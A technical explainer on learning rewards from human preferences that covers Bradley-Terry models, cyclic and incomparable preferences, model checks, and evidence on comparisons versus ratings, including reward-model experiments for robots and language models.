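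One way to deal with a cycle is to choose an option at random. The *von Neumann winner* is a set of probabilities for this choice that makes the chosen option win, on average, at least half its comparisons against any alternative. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest Bradley-Terry score because of its large win over B. The von Neumann winner gives A and B probabilities of 20% each and C a probability of 60%. Each option wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture.

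If one option beats every other by a majority, the von Neumann winner always picks that option. In the parcel example it would leave every parcel on the doorstep, so it doesn't protect a minority with a strong preference. But no rule has a better worst case when each person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the learner sees one anonymous comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues compare rules by the ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward under the rule. They scale each person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let $\eta$ be the largest possible reward gap in log-odds units. For large $\eta$, the worst ratio for the von Neumann winner is about $\eta/2$. For the option with the highest Bradley-Terry score, the worst ratio is at least about $\eta$ and grows no faster than $\eta^2$.

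### Cycles in long decision problems

Colaço Carr and colleagues extend this idea to robots that act indefinitely, in what they call a *Markov decision contest*. A margin $M$ says how strongly one state-action pair is preferred to another, and it can contain cycles. Let $z$ stand for a state-action pair, and let $d_\pi(z)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on it. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if its average margin against any rival policy $\rho$ is never negative:

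$$\sum_{z,\,w} d_\pi(z)\, d_\rho(w)\, M(z,w) \ge 0.$$

When the margins are differences in reward, this reduces to maximising average reward. Log-odds from the Bradley-Terry model would be such differences, but win rates generally wouldn't be.

They prove that if the starting point has no effect on any fixed policy's long-run behaviour, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and chooses actions with the same probabilities each time it reaches that state. The robot can then find an optimal policy by solving a linear program. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million policies that pick one fixed action in each state, but the program has only 51 variables.

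For larger problems, Hedged Policy Iteration scores each state-action pair by its average margin against the current policy's behaviour. It treats this score as a reward, estimates long-run values and shifts the policy towards better actions. The policy's average shortfall over $K$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

The new method was compared with an earlier one, SPPO, on 13 simulated control tasks, most of which lasted 2,048 steps. Two tasks had cyclic preferences. In 12 of the 13, the new method's confidence interval for learning efficiency was above SPPO's or overlapped it, though an overlap is weak evidence of an advantage. Because a program supplied the preferences, these tests show that the algorithm works on cycles, but not how often people's preferences are cyclic.

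### Allowing "I can't compare these"

An operator who has to choose between a fast, risky journey and a slow, safe one may pick at random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, her choices look the same as choices between two identical journeys. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets her answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

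The model gives each journey a separate reward for each objective. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first journey's leads. Each answer has a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Equal | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert/\sqrt2+\beta$ |

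The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily she gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ is her sensitivity to conflict. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0 and $\gamma$ = 1, she calls a journey that leads by 3 on both objectives "better" 88% of the time. If it leads by 3 on speed and trails by 3 on safety, she answers "incomparable" 95% of the time.

With unlimited answers, the robot can identify the sum of the objectives. If there are two objectives, it can also identify their separate rewards, but not which objective is which or the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards can fit the answers equally well. Fitting is also harder, because no model that treats conflict in this way has a convex loss. The robot can still find the policy with the highest total reward, and with two objectives it can also find policies that trade one objective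 for the other efficiently. Someone has to choose among these policies, and the developer must know the number of objectives in advance.

### Checking the fit

The simplest check is calibration on held-out comparisons. The robot fits the scores to some of the answers, predicts the rest, and groups the predictions by probability. The first option should win about 73% of the comparisons where its predicted chance of winning is 73%. With 400 comparisons in a group, chance can move that figure by about four percentage points. A developer whose reward model will serve new people should hold out all the answers from some people, instead of single answers.

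Good calibration doesn't rule out hidden groups. When customers compared only the doorstep and the locker, a prediction of 55% was exactly right, although every customer was certain. Asking the same people again would reveal the groups. The model predicts that two independent answers will agree 50.5% of the time, but each customer would give the same answer every time.

Counting cycles tests whether the options fit on one scale. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) counts a triple as a cycle only if all three win rates exceed 50% by a chosen margin. The margin matters because noise also creates cycles. If three options are equally good and the operator compares each pair once, her answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. A fair test compares the observed count with the count in answers simulated from the fitted model.

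The earlier loop test is a more sensitive check. It compares a directly measured difference with the sum of its parts. At the depot, with 100 comparisons of each pair, sampling error can make the two differ by up to about 0.9. The cycle in which each route wins two-thirds of the time gives a gap of 2.1, which is easy to detect. If A beat W 80% of the time instead of 88%, the gap would be only 0.6, which could be due to chance.

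The direction of the discrepancy can suggest a cause. If 5% of answers are random, the robot measures a true difference of 5 as 3.4 when it compares the two options directly, but as 4.7 when it adds up its measurements of five smaller steps, each with a true difference of 1.

These checks also depend on how finely the reward model distinguishes options. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from features too coarse to distinguish different options and one from preferences that no single scale can reproduce. In data on jokes and sushi, more detailed features reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. So a robot that describes journeys only by minutes and pedestrians may find few cycles because it treats many different journeys as the same.

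### Why keep an approximate model?

The Bradley-Terry model may still be worth using after it fails a test, because with enough answers a test will detect even a trivial misfit. The fitted scores still have a definite meaning. They give the closest Bradley-Terry model for the pairs compared, and with balanced comparisons they rank options by average win rate. The alternatives also have drawbacks. The regret model needs the best possible return from every state, the von Neumann winner may require the robot to act at random, and allowing people to answer that two options are incomparable makes the loss non-convex. In the delivery game, the simpler summed-reward model reached near-optimal returns once it had enough suitable data, even though it predicted people's answers less well.

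How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. When the steep route drains the battery, "B, then A" beats "A, then wait" by the difference between B and waiting, so any error that leaves B above waiting does not change the robot's choice. But if the robot must choose between B, worth 1, and a gamble with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of W, worth 1.1, overestimating B by slightly more than 0.1 would make it choose wrongly.

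## Do comparisons serve better than scores in practice?

The delivery robot's operator could avoid the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions by giving each journey a score, say from 1 to 5. Two scores show the size of a gap as well as its direction, and they put journeys on a common scale even if nobody compared them. But she has to use the numbers consistently, and if several people give scores, they all have to use them in the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A comparison is coarser, but these habits don't affect it, because an expert who gives every painting an extra point still prefers the same painting in each pair.

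### How much does a one-bit answer lose?

Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, but this discards the size of the difference. Suppose the operator forms a noisy impression of each journey, as in the hidden-utility derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, and the noise in each impression has a standard deviation of 1.28 units. She can report each impression as a score on the reward scale, or compare two impressions and report only which journey seemed better. The table shows how many answers of each kind the robot needs to measure the difference between two journeys to within half a unit, if half the scores go to each journey.

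| Reward difference | Comparisons | Scores, same noise | Scores, twice the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 101 | 404 |
| 1 | 78 | 101 | 404 |
| 2 | 146 | 101 | 404 |
| 4 | 870 | 101 | 404 |

With the same noise, estimating a difference of up to about 1.5 units takes fewer comparisons than scores, because each comparison draws on two impressions. Beyond that, comparisons saturate and more are needed, while the number of scores needed stays the same. If scoring doubles the noise, fewer comparisons than scores are needed up to about 3.2 units.

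Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, analyse this trade-off for $d$ items and $n$ answers, spread evenly over the items or pairs. Their scores have normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Their comparisons follow Thurstone's model with noise $\sigma_o$, and the items' true values lie between $-B$ and $B$. For scores, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For comparisons, it lies between

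$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right].$$

Here $\kappa$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ for the most lopsided pair possible. Comparing is certain to be better if $\sigma_c$ is more than $\sqrt5/\kappa$ times $\sigma_o$, and scoring is if $\sigma_c$ is less than $\sqrt{0.0008\kappa}$ times $\sigma_o$. If $B = \sigma_o$, the theorem settles the matter only if scores are at least 100 times as noisy as comparisons or less than 0.5% as noisy.

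Because the factor $d/n$ is the same in all three expressions, which format is better depends on the noise and the range of values, not on the number of items or answers. A developer can therefore choose a format by collecting a few answers of each kind on items with known values and estimating the noise. Shah and colleagues later proved that the errors also grow at the same rate for a wider family of link functions. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) adds that comparisons have no provable advantage if human bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both formats, so any advantage in estimating values has to come from how people answer.

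### Errors, agreement and time

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers to answer the same questions either by giving scores or by comparing pairs. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. The times are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
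|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their rows show how often workers disagreed. Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, which would be unlikely if people scored both items in their heads and then picked the higher one. Comparing was also faster, though probably partly because workers gave one answer for two items.

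Comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer and still give worse estimates, because each comparison carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the true values from the answers of five random workers in each format, and repeated this 100 times. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks.

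The painting experts each scored 50 paintings on five qualities, rested for two days and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the experts' agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores. All five experts gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, but for only 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues derived the comparisons from the experts' scores.

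This agreement took a lot of time to reach. Comparing took 108 hours in total and scoring took 7, or about 7.2 hours per expert against 28 minutes. The design involved about 24 comparisons per painting, but even with ten, which was generally enough for essays, each expert would have needed about three hours. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's. The ranking from three experts' scores had a correlation of 0.91 with their own panel's and took about 1.4 hours altogether. The 0.91 is inflated because three experts make up most of a panel of five, but it suggests that adding scorers can be a better use of time than adding comparisons.

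Small studies of other material differ on speed. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five raters averaged 25.3 seconds to score an abstract artwork and 13.9 seconds to compare two, but comparing improved agreement only for some of them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image. They weren't significantly faster when comparing, perhaps because it meant more reading, but they agreed more closely.

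People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If every pair had the same gap in Bradley-Terry score and the answers were independent, 68% agreement would mean that people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4 units.

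### Training policies on human answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that comparisons could train neural networks on complex tasks with a reasonable amount of human effort. They used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true reward from the learner. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, typically answering in three to five seconds. They could also answer that the clips were tied or that they couldn't tell. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from these comparisons, allowing for a 10% chance that an answer was random, while the policy trained on the model's scores.

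Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons, and each Atari game used 5,500. People judged less than 1% of the learner's experience. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, so people made about one comparison every 9,000 steps. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

On the robotics tasks, the learner nearly matched one that received the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of error-free simulated comparisons, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. In Qbert, the learner trained on human comparisons never passed the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a learner with the true reward, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking other cars. Each of these results with human comparisons came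 from a single run. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores by training another learner on the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither format was consistently better on Atari. The scores contained no human error, so inconsistent scoring can't explain the robotics result. The researchers suggest that rewards varied too much in size for the network to predict them easily. They had chosen comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores, but this test didn't measure human consistency.

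White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on ratings of single clips, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". To allow for each person's rating habits, their method sets the boundaries between classes so that the share of clips in each class matches that person's ratings. With simulated judges, ratings in five or six classes beat comparisons on a walking task with 1,000 questions. On a four-legged robot with 2,000 questions, two or three classes beat comparisons, but more classes made the results worse. White and colleagues report that ratings can also beat comparisons with human judges, who found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

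In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), policies trained on eight people's ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings, even though people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. The method learned from the order of the ratings, so ratings can be useful without being exact reward values.

### Scores and comparisons for language models

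Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both scores and comparisons for the same prompts and responses. Annotators saw two responses, scored each on a five-point scale, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no clear average preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

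The reward models all started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Some learned to predict the helpfulness scores by regression, minimising squared error, and others learned from comparisons. The *scaled* Bradley-Terry loss multiplies each comparison's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the stated strength of the preference. The models were tested on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better response the higher score in each of 2,985 pairs.

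| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

Extrapolation moves the network's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training changed them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters if training uses all the information in annotators' answers, including the strength of preferences. The best regression and scaled models differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of a test this size. The 0.7-point gain from combining the formats is also small, but it is plausible because annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

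Annotators could see both responses while they scored each one, so the data weren't a clean test of scoring in isolation. RewardBench also tests only the order of responses, but a developer who wants to discard all poor responses needs a threshold. Regression has an advantage here because its scores stay close to the annotators' scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The final Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and no number on that scale has a fixed meaning. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with the paintings. They solved it by taking paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and using them as fixed points for the comparisons.

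### Adding the strength of a preference

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, adds information about preference strength without asking people for scores. It infers strength from a signal such as response time, assuming that people answer faster when their preference is strong. People differ in speed, so the method ranks comparisons by strength only within a group, such as one person's answers, and then trains the reward model to reproduce these rankings.

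Suppose a person quickly chooses apples over oranges and slowly chooses bananas over grapes. If the reward model gives the winners leads of $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability of this result is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

Each 1 in the formula represents an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, which is always ranked last. Leads of 2 and 1, in that order, have a probability of 49%, while the reverse order has a probability of 22%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same for both orders. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

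In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary model with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. With agreement among the four people as the signal, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 percentage points, and ResponseRank matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' own ratings of preference strength raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Real response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to write reasons and answer other questions.

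The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, not the number of human answers. A developer who already has four answers per pair can use their agreement without collecting more, but one who normally collects a single answer would need three more for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies on simulated control tasks, using the true difference in returns as the signal. Results generally improved, but many of the changes were within the margin of error.

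### When simulated judges make mistakes

Many experiments replace people with a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters by comparing that program with five others on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One followed the Bradley-Terry model, one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, one gave more weight to the end of a clip, one declared close pairs ties, and one skipped pairs in which both clips were poor.

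Two leading algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, learned well from the perfect judge and from the judges who used ties or skipped questions. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions even worked better than perfect answers. But both algorithms often did poorly with the judge who made mistakes and the one who followed the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithms' reward models assumed exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so even the right model can't make up for too few answers when the answers are noisy.

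Random mistakes also make large reward gaps look smaller than they are. Lee and colleagues tried training on labels that gave the two options probabilities of 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, but the gains were marginal. Real judges may be noisier than one who errs at random 10% of the time. Such a judge would repeat an earlier answer 82% of the time, whereas the people who compared chatbot responses twice did so 68% of the time.

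### From short clips to long journeys

Most of the experiments with people involve a painting, a caption or a single response. They show how consistently people order such items, but a robot that adds up rewards over many decisions also needs a measure of how much better one option is than another. The control experiments involve long tasks, but the judges saw only short clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 15 to 60 steps, and Lee and colleagues used clips of 25 or 50 steps on tasks that gave frequent rewards. Neither experiment tests whether people can judge an action whose effects appear after the clip ends.

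Small errors also build up. Suppose the robot's reward model overvalues each step on one street by 0.02 units. Over a 25-step clip, the error is half a unit, which raises the clip's predicted win rate against an equally good clip from 50% to 62%. Detecting this error would take dozens of comparisons. Over a journey of 1,000 steps, the error is 20 units. Scores for short clips would have the same problem.

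Christiano and colleagues also made every episode the same length, because an early ending could reveal information about the task. Their results therefore don't show whether comparisons would work for deliveries that end at different times, where an unknown constant in the reward can change the best policy.

Longer clips would help with delayed effects, but they take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, so they chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening. The timing of the comparisons also matters. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learner in the game Pong sometimes avoided losing points without learning to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned too little from the early clips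 about the situations that the improved policy would reach.
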